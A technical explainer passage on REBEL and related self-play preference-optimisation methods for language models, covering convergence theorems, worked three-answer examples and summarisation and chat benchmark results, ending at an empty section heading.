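PPO usually gets its baseline from a value network, a separate large model that learns to predict the expected reward. A developer may then have to keep four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network. REBEL needs no value network because the other output in each pair supplies the baseline.

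PPO and REBEL also limit changes in different ways. PPO with a clip range of 0.2, the setting Gao and colleagues used for summarisation, stops pushing an output's probability up once it is 20% above its old value. In the worked example, the direct push on a stops at 40%, however high its reward. REBEL's target for the same round is 45%, and it would be higher if a had a larger lead. Clipping does not guarantee that the policy stays close to the old one either, because probabilities add up to one, so pushing b down can raise a past 40% after the direct push on a has stopped.

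For a fair comparison, Gao and colleagues also define an iterative version of DPO that samples new pairs in each round and labels the output with the higher reward as the winner. The table below shows how each method uses a pair in which y has the higher reward. The gap is r(x, y) − r(x, y').

| Method | Loss or update | Log-probabilities relative to |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL | loss (h/η − gap)² | current policy |
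| Iterative DPO | loss −ln σ(β · h) | current policy |
| IPO | loss (h − 1/(2β))² | reference policy |
| RLOO with two outputs | step along ½ · gap · (∇ln π(y) − ∇ln π(y')) | none |

Iterative DPO and IPO use only which response won, so they treat a reward gap of 0.001 like a gap of 5. REBEL's target is almost no change to the policy in the first case and a large change in the second. This should help when the reward model can distinguish small differences from large ones. It also makes REBEL more dependent on the reward model, because errors in the size of a gap become errors in the target.

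### The guarantee for imperfect regression

A real regression never fits every pair. Gao and colleagues' Theorem 1 therefore requires only a small average error on the kinds of pairs that occur in training. For some number ε, every round must satisfy:

average of [h/η − (r(x, y) − r(x, y'))]² ≤ ε

The average is over new prompts, with y from πₜ and y' from μ, and h uses the policy πₜ₊₁ that the round produces.

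The theorem compares REBEL's policies with another policy π*, and its guarantee also depends on how well μ covers π*'s outputs. The coverage coefficient C is the largest value of π*(y | x) / μ(y | x) over all prompts x and outputs y. If μ never produces an output that π* sometimes gives, C is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing about that comparison.

After T rounds with a suitable step size, at least one of the policies along the way satisfies:

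average reward of π* − average reward of that policy ≤ 2B · √(ln N / T) + √(10 · C · ε)

N is the number of possible outputs, and B is a limit on the size of the advantages that the regression implies. The proof assumes that the starting policy gives all outputs equal probability.

The first of the proof's three parts shows that if the error on reward differences is small, (1/η) · ln(πₜ₊₁/πₜ) is a good estimate of the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The estimate is good on average for outputs from both πₜ and μ. Each round is therefore an exact mirror descent step for a slightly wrong reward.

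The next step is the standard mirror descent argument. Whenever π* has an advantage over the current policy under this slightly wrong reward, the update reduces the divergence from π* to the policy by at least η times that advantage, minus a correction of at most η² · B². The divergence starts at no more than ln N and can't become negative, so the total advantage over all rounds is bounded. Dividing by T and choosing the best η gives the first term of the bound.

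The last part accounts for the error in the reward. The regression is accurate on average for outputs from μ, but the comparison concerns outputs from π*. An output is at most C times as likely under π* as under μ, so the average squared error grows by at most a factor of C, which gives the second term. Sampling y from the current policy is also necessary because an advantage is a difference from that policy's average reward, so the estimate must be accurate for its outputs too.

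The theorem's main attraction is that it turns reinforcement learning into a series of prediction problems, but its numerical guarantee for language models is very weak. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about e^573 possible texts of 53 tokens, so reducing the first term to a tenth of B would take about 229,000 rounds. The proof also works with the actual divergence between π* and the starting policy in place of ln N. If that divergence were 30, the number of rounds would fall to 12,000.

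Coverage is a bigger problem, because the ratio applies to whole texts. If π* gives every token of a 53-token summary twice the probability that μ does, the ratio for that summary is about nine million billion. Using the current policy as μ can make coverage worse during training. In the worked example, the coefficient for a policy that always gives c rises from 3 to about 61 after ten rounds, because the trained policy rarely produces c by then.

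The theorem also doesn't identify which of the policies is good, and the good one may not be the last. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for the final policy, but it requires every round to end extremely close to the exponential solution. For ten rounds and K = 3, the divergence must be at most about 0.000016.

It is uncertain how well REBEL's regressions fit in practice. Gao and colleagues report a relatively low squared error throughout the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter summarisation model, whose rewards mostly lay between −10 and 10. But they measured this error on the training pairs, while the theorem concerns the error on new pairs.

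The step sizes in the REBEL experiments also suggest that some regressions ended far from their targets. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, raising η from 1 to 2 reduced the final divergence from the reference policy from 29.0 to 16.9, although accurate regressions with a larger step size should move the policy further. One chat experiment used an η of one million in its first round. Even a reward gap of 0.01 then gives h a target of 10,000, which no usable policy could reach. When targets are this distant, the squared loss acts almost like a policy gradient weighted by the reward gap, and the description of REBEL as approximate mirror descent no longer fits.

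### A fixed reward still ranks the answers

In the worked example, one can apply the exact update to the fitted Bradley-Terry scores with η = 1, starting from equal probabilities:

| Rounds | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| 3 | 69% | 11% | 20% |
| 5 | 85% | 4% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | under 1% | 2% |

Although the regression has no error here, ten rounds produce the same policy as ordinary reward-based training with β = 0.1, and that policy still loses to answer c. Theorem 1 does not rule this out, because it concerns average reward, not how often people prefer one policy's outputs to another's.

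In many of their experiments, Gao and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original reference policy:

reward model's score − γ · ln(πₜ(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

This stops the policy from becoming ever more extreme but does not remove the ranking. With exact updates and a small enough step size, the policy approaches the usual solution with β = γ. With γ = 0.05, the value used for summarisation, the policy in the example would give answer *a* more than 99.9% of the time.

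The loss contains only differences in reward, but it still relies on a score for each answer. Differences between fixed scores always sum to zero around a loop, unlike the judges' win margins. Replacing the reward differences in the loss with the raw margins would not solve this, because the values of h also sum to zero around a loop for every possible policy. No policy could therefore fit all three margins in a single round. To keep the policy from settling on one answer, the reward has to change as the policy changes, as the self-play reward does.

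## Extending the regression to intransitive preferences

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues extend REBEL to intransitive preferences by replacing the fixed reward with the self-play reward:

rₜ(x, y) = average of l(y, y'') over outputs y'' from πₜ

The regression stays the same, but the rewards now depend on what the policy produces. In the worked example, the reward for answer c is 0.1 against a policy that always gives a, and −0.2 against one that always gives b.

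### A third output as the opponent

A developer can't average over every text the policy might produce. REBEL therefore draws a third output y'' from πₜ and compares both members of the pair with it. The loss is:

[h/η − (l(y, y'') − l(y', y''))]²

As before, y comes from πₜ, y' comes from the base distribution μ, and h compares their changes in log-probability.

Suppose the policy gives the three answers equally often and the pair is a and b. If the third output is a or b, the target is 0.6. If it is c, the target is −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3. The average is 0.3, which is the difference between the self-play rewards of a and b (1/6 and −2/15). A squared loss is lowest at the average of its targets, so with enough samples the regression's prediction approaches 0.3.

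The noise does make training harder to monitor. On this pair, even a policy whose h/η is exactly 0.3 has an average loss of 0.18, so a developer can't tell from the training loss alone how accurate the regression is. Comparing each pair with several third outputs and averaging the results would reduce the noise.

Often the judge only picks a winner. Let o(y, y'') be 1 if the judge prefers y and 0 otherwise. For this case the appendix gives the target o(y, y') − o(y', y''), which has a mistake in its first term: y should also face the third output. The appendix also gives the label's mean as the win margin l, when it is the preference probability P. Since l = 2P − 1, the correct target is:

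2 · [o(y, y'') − o(y', y'')]

Leaving out the factor of 2 halves the update, and doubling the step size η restores it. The mistake in the first term also affects only the step size if both y and y' come from the current policy, because the best fit to the printed target is then three quarters of the difference in self-play reward. With any other base distribution, the printed formula can push the policy in the wrong direction.

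### When two outputs are enough

The third output is unnecessary when both outputs in each pair are drawn independently from πₜ. In that case, the scores that best fit the win margins are the average win margins. Since h/η is also a difference between two scores, regressing it directly on l(y, y') has the same solution as the three-output version. This saves one output and one comparison per pair. The cyclic part of the margins remains in the loss as an error that no policy can remove, but it averages to zero for each output and so doesn't change the solution.

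The shortcut fails if the second output comes from a source other than the policy. Suppose the policy is uniform but μ always gives c, as a fixed collection of human-written answers might. Every comparison is then against c, which beats a by 0.1 and loses to b by 0.2. With η = 1, regression on these margins produces a policy with 29% a, 39% b and 32% c. The three-output version produces 39% a, 29% b and 32% c, because it compares both members of each pair with the policy's own outputs. A developer who wants to train on existing answers therefore needs the third output.

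### One policy in place of two players

The usual way to solve a game with opposite payoffs is to run two no-regret learning algorithms against each other. An algorithm is no-regret if its average payoff eventually comes arbitrarily close to that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The players' average policies then approach a Nash equilibrium. For language models, this requires keeping two large models in memory, and training them against each other is often unstable.

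Swamy and colleagues prove that one model is enough to approximate a minimax winner. If both players start from the same policy, the symmetry of the win margin gives them the same rewards, so they make the same updates and their policies stay identical. The second player can therefore be left out. If the algorithm's total regret after T rounds is Reg(T), the equal mixture of all its policies is within 2 · Reg(T)/T of a minimax winner. The exponential update that REBEL approximates is a no-regret algorithm, so the result applies to it.

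Self-play can converge faster when one option beats all the others. If it beats each of them by more than some margin Δ, and no margin between the others exceeds Δ, the distance from the minimax winner shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T.

In a small test, Swamy and colleagues combined three populations that each ranked three options consistently, but whose majority preferences together formed a cycle. Self-play came very close to the minimax winner for a range of population sizes. A method that kept refitting a reward model during training ended up choosing only one option.

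### Why the policy circles while its average converges

The worked example starts with equal probabilities for answers a, b and c. Their self-play rewards are 1/6, −2/15 and −1/30, and an exact update with η = 1 changes their probabilities to 0.391, 0.289 and 0.320. Their probabilities under the minimax winner π* are 0.222, 0.111 and 0.667. The update lowers the probabilities of both b and c, although c's probability under π* is twice its starting value. The KL divergence from π* to the policy rises from 0.250 to 0.258.

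This is not bad luck in the first round. The exponential update changes the divergence as follows:

KL(π* ‖ πₜ₊₁) = KL(π* ‖ πₜ) + ln Zₜ − η · l(π*, πₜ)

The last term is zero in the worked example, because every policy that uses only these three answers ties with the minimax winner. Zₜ is the average of exp(η · rₜ) over the policy's outputs. The rewards average zero, since any policy ties with itself. The exponentials of numbers that average zero have an average of at least one, so ln Zₜ is positive unless all the rewards are zero. A policy that starts anywhere other than the minimax winner therefore never reaches it, and the divergence rises in every round.

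The table continues the exact updates with η = 1. The average is the equal mixture of all policies before the round shown.

| Rounds | Policy (a, b, c) | Duality gap | Average (a, b, c) | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.33 | | |
| 20 | 38%, under 1%, 62% | 0.07 | 51%, 8%, 41% | 0.07 |
| 40 | 8%, 1%, 91% | 0.27 | 36%, 4%, 60% | 0.05 |
| 60 | 2%, 15%, 83% | 0.31 | 25%, 4%, 70% | 0.03 |
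| 80 | 59%, 19%, 21% | 0.19 | 22%, 13%, 65% | 0.02 |

The policy moves towards a, then towards c, which beats a, then towards b, which beats c, and then back to a. The first loop takes about 77 rounds, and by round 80 the divergence from the minimax winner has reached 0.48. Meanwhile, the average has come close to the minimax winner's 22%, 11% and 67%.

Every new policy beats the one before it. The first update wins 50.8% of comparisons with the uniform policy it started from. But these improvements don't accumulate, because preferences between policies are intransitive, just as they are between answers. After 60 rounds, the policy wins only 47.8% of comparisons with the uniform policy.

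The average converges because the log-probabilities keep a record of past rewards. Starting from equal probabilities, after T rounds any two answers satisfy:

ln(π_T(y) / π_T(y')) = η · T · [l(y, π̄) − l(y', π̄)]

Here π̄ is the average policy. After 80 rounds, a is about three times as likely as b, so the left side is 1.12, and a's margin against π̄ is only 1.12/80 = 0.014 larger than b's. If the log-probabilities grow more slowly than the number of rounds, all answers end up with the same margin against π̄. That margin must be zero because π̄ ties with itself. No answer then beats π̄, so π̄ is a minimax winner.

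The step size η has to be small for this to work. With a fixed η, the loops keep widening until the policy gives some answers almost no probability, and the log-probabilities grow too fast. Cutting η to a tenth reduces the rise in divergence per round to about a hundredth, but a loop then takes ten times as many rounds, so the policy drifts outwards about a tenth as much per loop. The guarantees therefore use a step size proportional to 1/√T.

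Swamy and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a simulated four-legged robot. They used a circular preference in which each finishing position loses to positions a little further round the starting point, and positions further from the start are better. The minimax winner should spread its finishing positions evenly around a circle, but the robot's finishing position moved round the circle during training, so it matched that even spread only when averaged over the run.

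### The guarantee for the extension

Gao and colleagues' Theorem 2 allows for imperfect regression. As in Theorem 1, the average squared error in every round must be at most ε, this time for differences in self-play reward. After T rounds with a suitable step size, the equal mixture of the policies has a duality gap of at most:

4B · √(ln N / T) + 2 · √(10 · C · ε)

N is again the number of possible outputs, and B bounds the size of the advantages that the regression implies. The coverage coefficient C is now the largest ratio π(y | x) / μ(y | x) across all policies π, not just for one comparison policy.

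The theorem does not cover the final policy, which developers normally release. To use the mixture, they would have to keep every policy from the run and pick one at random for each request. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) call this unrealistic for their own method, which has the same kind of guarantee. They suggest releasing the policy that does best on validation data. That is sensible if one policy is clearly better than the rest, but if the policies beat each other in a cycle, which one does best depends on the opponents in the validation data.

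The first term shrinks very slowly. With 53-token texts, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and B = 1, it takes about 920,000 rounds to fall to 0.1. As with Theorem 1, training takes fewer rounds if it starts near the relevant policies. For opponents with a divergence of at most 30 from the starting policy, it takes 48,000. In their summarisation experiments, which used a fixed reward model, Gao and colleagues made one pass over 117,000 prompts in batches of 512, or about 230 rounds. After that many rounds, the first term is still 6.3 in general, which is above the duality gap's maximum of 2, and 1.4 for the closer opponents.

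The second term is worse. An opponent may always produce the same output, so C is one divided by the smallest probability that μ assigns to any output. Even if μ were uniform over all 53-token texts, C would be about 10^249. Using the current policy as μ doesn't help. In the worked example, C starts at 3 and reaches 410 by round 27, when the policy has almost stopped producing b.

With a fixed reward, a developer only needs accurate estimates for the outputs of the policy they hope to match. The requirement is stronger here because a minimax winner must not lose to any opponent, and an output missing from the data could be the one that beats it. If the data in the worked example never included c, training would settle on a, and nothing in the data would show that most judges prefer c to a.

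Gao and colleagues conjecture that this is unavoidable with general preferences, but they leave the question open. They cite proofs that, in games with two opposing players, data covering only the equilibrium are not enough to find it. Those proofs don't settle the question because they concern fixed datasets, whereas REBEL collects new comparisons in every round.

One reply is that developers don't need protection against every conceivable opponent. Rosset and colleagues expect fine-tuning to keep policies within a limited region, so that worst-case ratios overstate the problem. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy π₀ puts a bound on these ratios. In the regularised game of Munos and colleagues, the best response to any policy gives each output at most e^(1/β) times its probability under π₀. If μ = π₀ and β = 0.1, C is at most about 22,000.

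This is far smaller than 10^249, but the average squared error would still have to be about one hundred-millionth for the second term to fall to 0.1. With β = 0.01, the limit on C rises to about 10^43. The narrower guarantee also covers only opponents subject to the penalty, and others can still beat the regularised equilibrium.

### Other self-play methods

Several groups turned self-play into a loss for language models at about the same time. Their methods approximate similar exponential updates but treat the normalising term and the regression target differently.

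| Method | Normalising term | Target | Log-probabilities relative to |
|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL's extension | cancels within a pair | difference in margin against a third output | current policy |
| SPPO | replaced by η/2 | η times one output's win rate | current policy |
| Direct Nash Optimization | cancels within a pair | difference in win rate; in practice, only the winner | current policy |
| Online IPO | cancels within a pair | 1/(2β) in the winner's favour | reference policy |
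| INPO | cancels within a pair | η/2 in the winner's favour | mixture of both |

#### SPPO

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, fit each output separately. Their method, SPPO, samples several outputs for each prompt, compares them with one another to estimate win rates, and minimises:

[ln(π(y | x) / πₜ(y | x)) − η · (P(y ≻ πₜ | x) − ½)]²

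P(y ≻ πₜ | x) is the average probability that y beats an output of the current policy. The exact update would subtract ln Z instead of η/2. Wu and colleagues justify the constant by assuming that each output in a pair is equally likely to be the certain winner. A more general reason is that every policy beats itself half the time, so η/2 is η times the average reward. Moonshot made a similar approximation when it trained its Kimi models with ordinary rewards, which also makes updates smaller.

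The error is small for small steps. In the first round of the worked example, a step equivalent to η = 1 on the margins gives targets of 39.4%, 29.2% and 32.2%, which add up to 100.8%. With a step ten times as large, the target for a alone is 176%. No policy can reach that, so the regression can only fit the targets approximately.

Wu and colleagues avoid pairs because a paired loss controls only the gap between two outputs. The probabilities of both could fall while the gap widens, and the lost probability could go to texts that no judge has seen. An exact fit over all pairs would rule this out, but training on a few sampled pairs may not. SPPO's loss gives each sampled output its own target, but it relies on a slightly wrong normalising term.

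#### Direct Nash Optimization

Rosset and colleagues use pairs to cancel the normalising term, as REBEL does, but their loss is cross-entropy. The target is the logistic function σ of the difference in win rates. In the first round of the worked example, a wins 58% of the time and b 43%, so the target is σ(0.15), or 0.54.

This loss needs accurate win rates. A developer can't use single comparisons as targets, as REBEL's squared loss allows, because the average of the logistic function over noisy differences is not the logistic function of their average. Exact win rates can't be obtained in practice, so Rosset and colleagues use a simpler version. They rank several of the policy's answers together with one from GPT-4, keep pairs with a large difference in win rate, and apply the DPO loss relative to the current policy. This discards the size of the difference. The win rates also no longer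 measure performance against the policy alone, because GPT-4's answer is among the opponents.

#### Online IPO

In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) keep the IPO loss but draw both outputs from the current policy, still measuring log-probabilities relative to the fixed reference policy. This changes the objective from an average win rate against fixed opponents to a game. They prove that the only possible fixed point of training is the equilibrium of the regularised game, and that the average gradient points in the same direction as the self-play gradient.

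By contrast, Calandriello and colleagues show that when there are two possible outputs, the regularised equilibrium is not a resting point of online DPO unless judges prefer each output half the time. Generating new pairs in each round is therefore not enough to reach the equilibrium, because the loss also matters.

Online IPO has to take small steps on fresh samples. If a developer fully solved the regression before sampling again, each new policy would be the best reply to the previous one. In the worked example with β = 0.01, the policy would produce almost only a, then almost only c, then b, then a again.

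#### INPO

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, prevent these jumps by keeping each policy close to both the current policy and the reference policy. The exact update in INPO, their method, is:

πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x)^(1 − ηβ) · π₀(y | x)^(ηβ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ | x))

Its loss uses the same two-output shortcut that works for REBEL. For each pair, the target is a change of η/2 in favour of the winner, whatever the true win margin. Opposing votes on similar pairs partly cancel, so the regression recovers the average win rates without estimating them directly. Zhang and colleagues call sampling from the current policy crucial for this result.

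Their experiments don't meet that condition. For each prompt, they generated eight answers, picked the best and worst using either a knockout tournament with a preference model or a reward model's ranking, and trained on those two. The two answers are not independent draws from the policy, so the proof doesn't cover this procedure. Choosing extremes may still help in practice because it gives clearer comparisons.

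If Gao and colleagues had combined the self-play reward with their penalty for leaving the reference policy, γ · ln(πₜ/π₀), an exact fit would have given REBEL the same update as INPO, apart from a rescaling of η and β. The main remaining difference is that REBEL can use the size of a preference model's predicted margin, while INPO uses only the winner.

### Making the final policy converge

The pull towards the reference policy also stops the policy from circling. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if π* is now the equilibrium of the regularised game, INPO's exact updates satisfy:

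KL(π* ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ηβ) · KL(π* ‖ πₜ) + 8M²η²

M is at least 1 and depends on how far the policies can move from the reference policy. The first term is the pull inwards, which is proportional to η. The second allows for the outward drift, which is proportional to η². For small enough steps the pull is stronger, and with steps that shrink over time the final policy converges. After T rounds, its divergence is at most:

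32M² / (β² · (T + 1))

With β = 0.1, this bound guarantees a divergence of 0.1 only after about 32,000 rounds. Zhang and colleagues trained for three rounds, although each used a large new set of prompts. The bound is probably pessimistic, but it can't explain results from such short runs.

#### Nash-MD

Nash-MD, an earlier method by Munos and colleagues, also makes the final policy converge. In each round, it forms a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies by multiplying powers of their probabilities and rescaling. The exponential update starts from this mixture, as in INPO, but Nash-MD also draws opponents from the mixture instead of the current policy. Opponents closer to the fixed reference change less from round to round, which makes the rewards steadier.

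Sampling whole texts from a geometric mixture is impractical because rescaling its probabilities requires a sum over every possible text. Developers therefore mix the two models' predictions one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution. Calandriello and colleagues also examine a version in which training compares outputs from a mixture with a fixed share s of the reference policy. At the resting point, the mixture, not the trained policy, is the equilibrium of a game with penalty β/(1 − s). With s = 0.125, this penalty is about 14% higher than the β the developer set.

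#### Reaching the minimax winner itself

INPO and Nash-MD converge to the regularised equilibrium, which is still far from the minimax winner at β = 0.1 in the worked example. Reducing β brings the equilibrium closer to the minimax winner but weakens the regularisation that makes the final policy converge.

Magnetic Preference Optimization avoids this by updating the reference policy, which it treats as a magnet. Training approaches the equilibrium for the current magnet, and the resulting policy then becomes the new magnet. Each equilibrium is closer to the minimax winner than the magnet that produced it, so repeating these steps can bring the policy to the minimax winner without shrinking β to zero.

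Proximal-point methods follow the same principle in its purest form. In each round, they solve a regularised game with the current policy as the reference. The new policy therefore satisfies:

πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x) · exp(η · rₜ₊₁(x, y))

The reward now measures success against the new policy instead of the old one, which reverses the sign of the drift. The logarithm of the normalising term becomes −KL(πₜ₊₁ ‖ πₜ), which can't be positive, so the divergence from the minimax winner falls in every round where the policy changes. In the worked example with η = 1, the first proximal step reduces the divergence from 0.250 to 0.242, while the ordinary update increases it to 0.258.

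The new policy appears on both sides of the equation, so each round requires solving a smaller game. Extragradient methods approximate the solution with two updates. They first make an ordinary update to get a trial policy, then return to the old policy and update it with rewards measured against the trial policy. In the worked example, the ordinary update gives a trial policy of 39.1% a, 28.9% b and 32.0% c. The second update gives 38.7%, 28.3% and 33.0%, and its divergence from the minimax winner is also 0.242. The second update requires another round of sampling and regression.

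Optimistic mirror descent avoids most of that overhead by predicting the next reward from the last two. It replaces rₜ with 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁, which assumes the reward will keep changing in the same direction. Swamy and colleagues suggest it as a way to make the final policy converge, and *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) applies it to language models. In the worked example with η = 1, when the policy is close to the minimax winner, the ordinary update moves it about 0.7% further away each round, while the optimistic update moves it about 0.7% closer.

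REBEL's regression could carry out any of these updates, since each multiplies a policy's probabilities by the exponential of a reward. For the extragradient method, the trial policy would generate the third output y'' during the second update. The optimistic method would require opponents from both the current and the previous policy. Gao and colleagues' own extension uses only the current policy as the opponent, so even with exact regression it has the circling problem unless the developer adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

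## Evidence from language models

Exact updates on three answers show what the self-play reward should do, but a language model can only approximate those updates. Several groups have trained language models with methods designed for intransitive preferences, though few of their experiments could show whether preference cycles affected the results.

### What a test would need

To test whether relative-reward regression works when preferences form cycles, a researcher needs a judge whose preferences can do so, such as a preference model or a panel of people. The researcher then has to measure how often cycles occur on the training prompts, because otherwise a better result could have some other cause. Training should run twice with the same regression, prompts and amount of computation, once with scores from a reward model and once with the self-play reward. The judge should then compare every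 pair of resulting policies.

Most benchmarks compare each model's answers with those of one fixed reference model, rather than with every other model's, and report the win rate. Each model then has a single score, so the models can always be ranked, even if the judge's preferences are intransitive.

Take three policies that always give answer a, b or c from the worked example. Their win rates depend on which of them serves as the reference:

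| Reference | Always a | Always b | Always c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 50% | 20% | 55% | c, a, b |
| Always b | 80% | 50% | 40% | a, b, c |
| Always c | 45% | 60% | 50% | b, c, a |

Each row looks like an ordinary leaderboard, but a different policy ranks first against each reference. A researcher who saw only one row would have no reason to suspect a cycle.

Xu and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in AlpacaEval, which normally uses GPT-4-Turbo as its reference. The 20 models they tested formed no cycle, but their order changed with the reference. A round-robin tournament gave a ranking closer to the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena, with a rank correlation of 96.4% instead of 95.0%. They computed the tournament ranking with a Bradley-Terry model, so it couldn't show a cycle either, and finding one requires the full table of win rates.

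A method can also score worse against a fixed reference because it has reached its target, the minimax winner. For instance, a policy that always gives answer a has a higher win rate than the minimax winner against a reference that gives all three answers equally often, even though c beats a. The tournament should therefore include opponents trained specifically to beat each candidate, which is one way to estimate the duality gap.

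The choice of prompts also affects how many comparisons a test needs. Suppose 5% of prompts have a cycle like the one in the worked example. A rate of 5% is near the lower end of those that Xu and colleagues measured with GPT-4-Turbo. Training towards the minimax winner would lower the best opponent's win rate by five points on those prompts, but by only a quarter of a point overall. Detecting such a small change would take well over 100,000 comparisons, far more than a test on prompts with known cycles would need.

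### REBEL on summarisation

Gao and colleagues tested REBEL in 2024 on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. They used Pythia, a family of open research models, in three sizes. Each model first learned to imitate the human summaries and then trained on scores from a reward model of its own size. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the human ones for 600 posts. The figures are averages over three random seeds, except for some of the 6.9-billion-parameter baselines:

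| Parameters | Method | Win rate | Reward score | KL from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | Imitation only | 24.9% | −0.51 | |
| | DPO | 42.7% | 0.10 | 29.6 |
| | Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 1.73 | 29.7 |
| | PPO | 51.7% | 1.74 | 29.3 |
| | REBEL | 55.1% | 1.84 | 32.6 |
| 2.8 billion | Imitation only | 28.2% | −0.38 | |
| | DPO | 53.7% | 2.40 | 64.3 |
| | Iterative DPO | 63.1% | 2.37 | 28.1 |
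| | PPO | 67.4% | 2.37 | 27.2 |
| | REBEL | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 |
| 6.9 billion | Imitation only | 45.2% | | |
| | DPO | 68.4% | | |
| | PPO | 77.6% | | |
| | RLOO, four outputs | 77.9% | | |
| | REBEL | 78.1% | | |

REBEL beat PPO by 3.4 points at the smallest size and by 2.8 at the middle one. The standard deviation across seeds was about 1.4 points for both methods, so each difference has a standard error of about 1.1. The advantage is probably real, although three seeds is a small sample. REBEL also moved further from the starting model than PPO did, which may explain part of its higher reward.

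At 6.9 billion parameters, the methods are practically equal. REBEL leads PPO by half a point, which is less than REBEL's standard deviation of 1.7 across seeds. Gao and colleagues took the PPO and RLOO results at this size from other papers rather than running those methods themselves.

Iterative DPO is a more controlled comparison, because it trains on the same kind of pairs but ignores the size of the reward gap. REBEL beat it by 7.9 points with the smallest model and by 7.1 with the next size up. This is good evidence that the size of the reward gap is useful information, at least on this task.

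The DPO result for the 2.8-billion-parameter model also shows why reward scores alone are a poor measure. DPO's summaries scored slightly higher than PPO's, yet GPT-4 preferred them to the human summaries 53.7% of the time, against 67.4% for PPO's. DPO had moved more than twice as far from the starting model as PPO had, and the reward model is less reliable at greater distances.

Gao and colleagues measured time and memory for the 2.8-billion-parameter models on batches of 512 prompts. REBEL, which has no value network, ran faster than PPO and needed less memory. It also used less time and memory than RLOO with four outputs per prompt, and about as much as iterative DPO or RLOO with two outputs. Ordinary DPO and REINFORCE used even less but had lower win rates.

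### REBEL on chat

For general chat, Gao and colleagues first trained OpenChat-3.5, a seven-billion-parameter model. They compared REBEL with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA), which another group had used with the same starting model, prompts and reward model. They then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on large batches, pairing the best and worst of five answers to each prompt.

The table gives results on three benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures win rates against GPT-4-Turbo, with and without an adjustment for answer length. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to 80 open-ended questions. Arena-Hard compares answers to difficult prompts with those from a fixed reference model.

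| Model | AlpacaEval, adjusted | AlpacaEval, unadjusted | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.2% | 11.7% | 7.69 | |
| with APA | 14.7% | 14.2% | 7.43 | |
| with REBEL | 17.3% | 12.8% | 8.06 | |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9% | 22.6% | 8.10 | 22.3% |
| with DPO | 44.9% | 41.6% | 8.11 | 34.0% |
| with REBEL, round 1 | 48.3% | 41.8% | 8.13 | 34.5% |
| with REBEL, round 2 | 50.0% | 48.5% | 8.07 | 30.4% |
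| with REBEL, round 3 | 49.7% | 48.1% | 8.01 | 30.0% |

Gao and colleagues write that REBEL outperformed APA on both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval, REBEL had the higher length-adjusted win rate, but APA had the higher unadjusted win rate.

With Llama 3, DPO and the first round of REBEL trained on the same pairs, so the comparison again shows the effect of using reward gaps instead of labels. REBEL scored 3.4 points higher than DPO on the adjusted AlpacaEval score, but the two differed negligibly on the other benchmarks. The advantage was much smaller than on summarisation, possibly because the best and worst of five answers usually differ a lot, so a label loses less information.

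Later rounds raised the AlpacaEval scores further, while the Arena-Hard score fell from 34.5% to 30.0%. These results are weak evidence about cycles because the two benchmarks use different prompts as well as different opponents, though one would expect a similar pattern if each new policy beat some opponents and lost to others. Gao and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted the training prompts.

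### Scalar rewards in every REBEL experiment

All these experiments used a reward model that gives each answer one score. ArmoRM, the reward model for Llama 3, rates answers on several attributes but combines the ratings into one score. REBEL therefore always trained towards a ranking. Its results support the regression as a way to optimise a reward, but they are not evidence for or against the extension to intransitive preferences.

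In the abstract of the first version of the paper, Gao and colleagues wrote that REBEL can "handle" intransitive preferences. In later versions they wrote that it can "be extended to handle" them, which is more accurate and is the wording they had already used in the first version's introduction. They had derived the extension and proved a bound for it, but had not run it. In their conclusion, they left to future work the question of whether REBEL would benefit from preference models as other methods had.

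### Self-play on constructed cycles

In the best-controlled experiment on cycles, Swamy and colleagues used a small test with three options in a cycle and no language model. Self-play came close to the minimax winner, while a policy trained with a reward model settled on one option. Both policies trained with PPO and had networks of the same size, so only the source of the reward differed. The self-play policy's reward was an option's win rate against recently chosen options, and the other policy's reward came from a Bradley-Terry model that the researchers kept refitting.

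The experiment had known preference cycles and used the same optimiser for both policies. With three options, the minimax winner can be computed exactly, so each policy's distance from it is a suitable measure of success.

The reward model's poor performance is a little surprising, because Bradley-Terry scores fitted to fresh samples from the current policy rank options in the same order as the self-play reward. Swamy and colleagues note that frequent refitting should make the two methods similar, and they suggest that the remaining difference may come from the reward model's training data. Their reward model learned from a store of past behaviour, so its scores partly reflected comparisons with behaviour that the policy no longer produced. This way of refitting failed, but a reward model trained only on fresh comparisons might do better.

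Better results from self-play aren't enough to show that human preferences are cyclic. In their other experiments, on simulated control tasks, a true reward function determined every preference, so there were no cycles. Self-play still often learned at least as quickly as the method with a reward model. An advantage on a language benchmark could also arise without cycles.

Self-play was less successful when Swamy and colleagues flipped some of the preferences at random. It matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out errors across many comparisons, while their self-play method used each judgment directly. People shown the same comparison twice make the same choice only some of the time, so this weakness could matter for language models. A learned preference model might fix this, but they did not test one.

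### A round-robin tournament between summarisation policies

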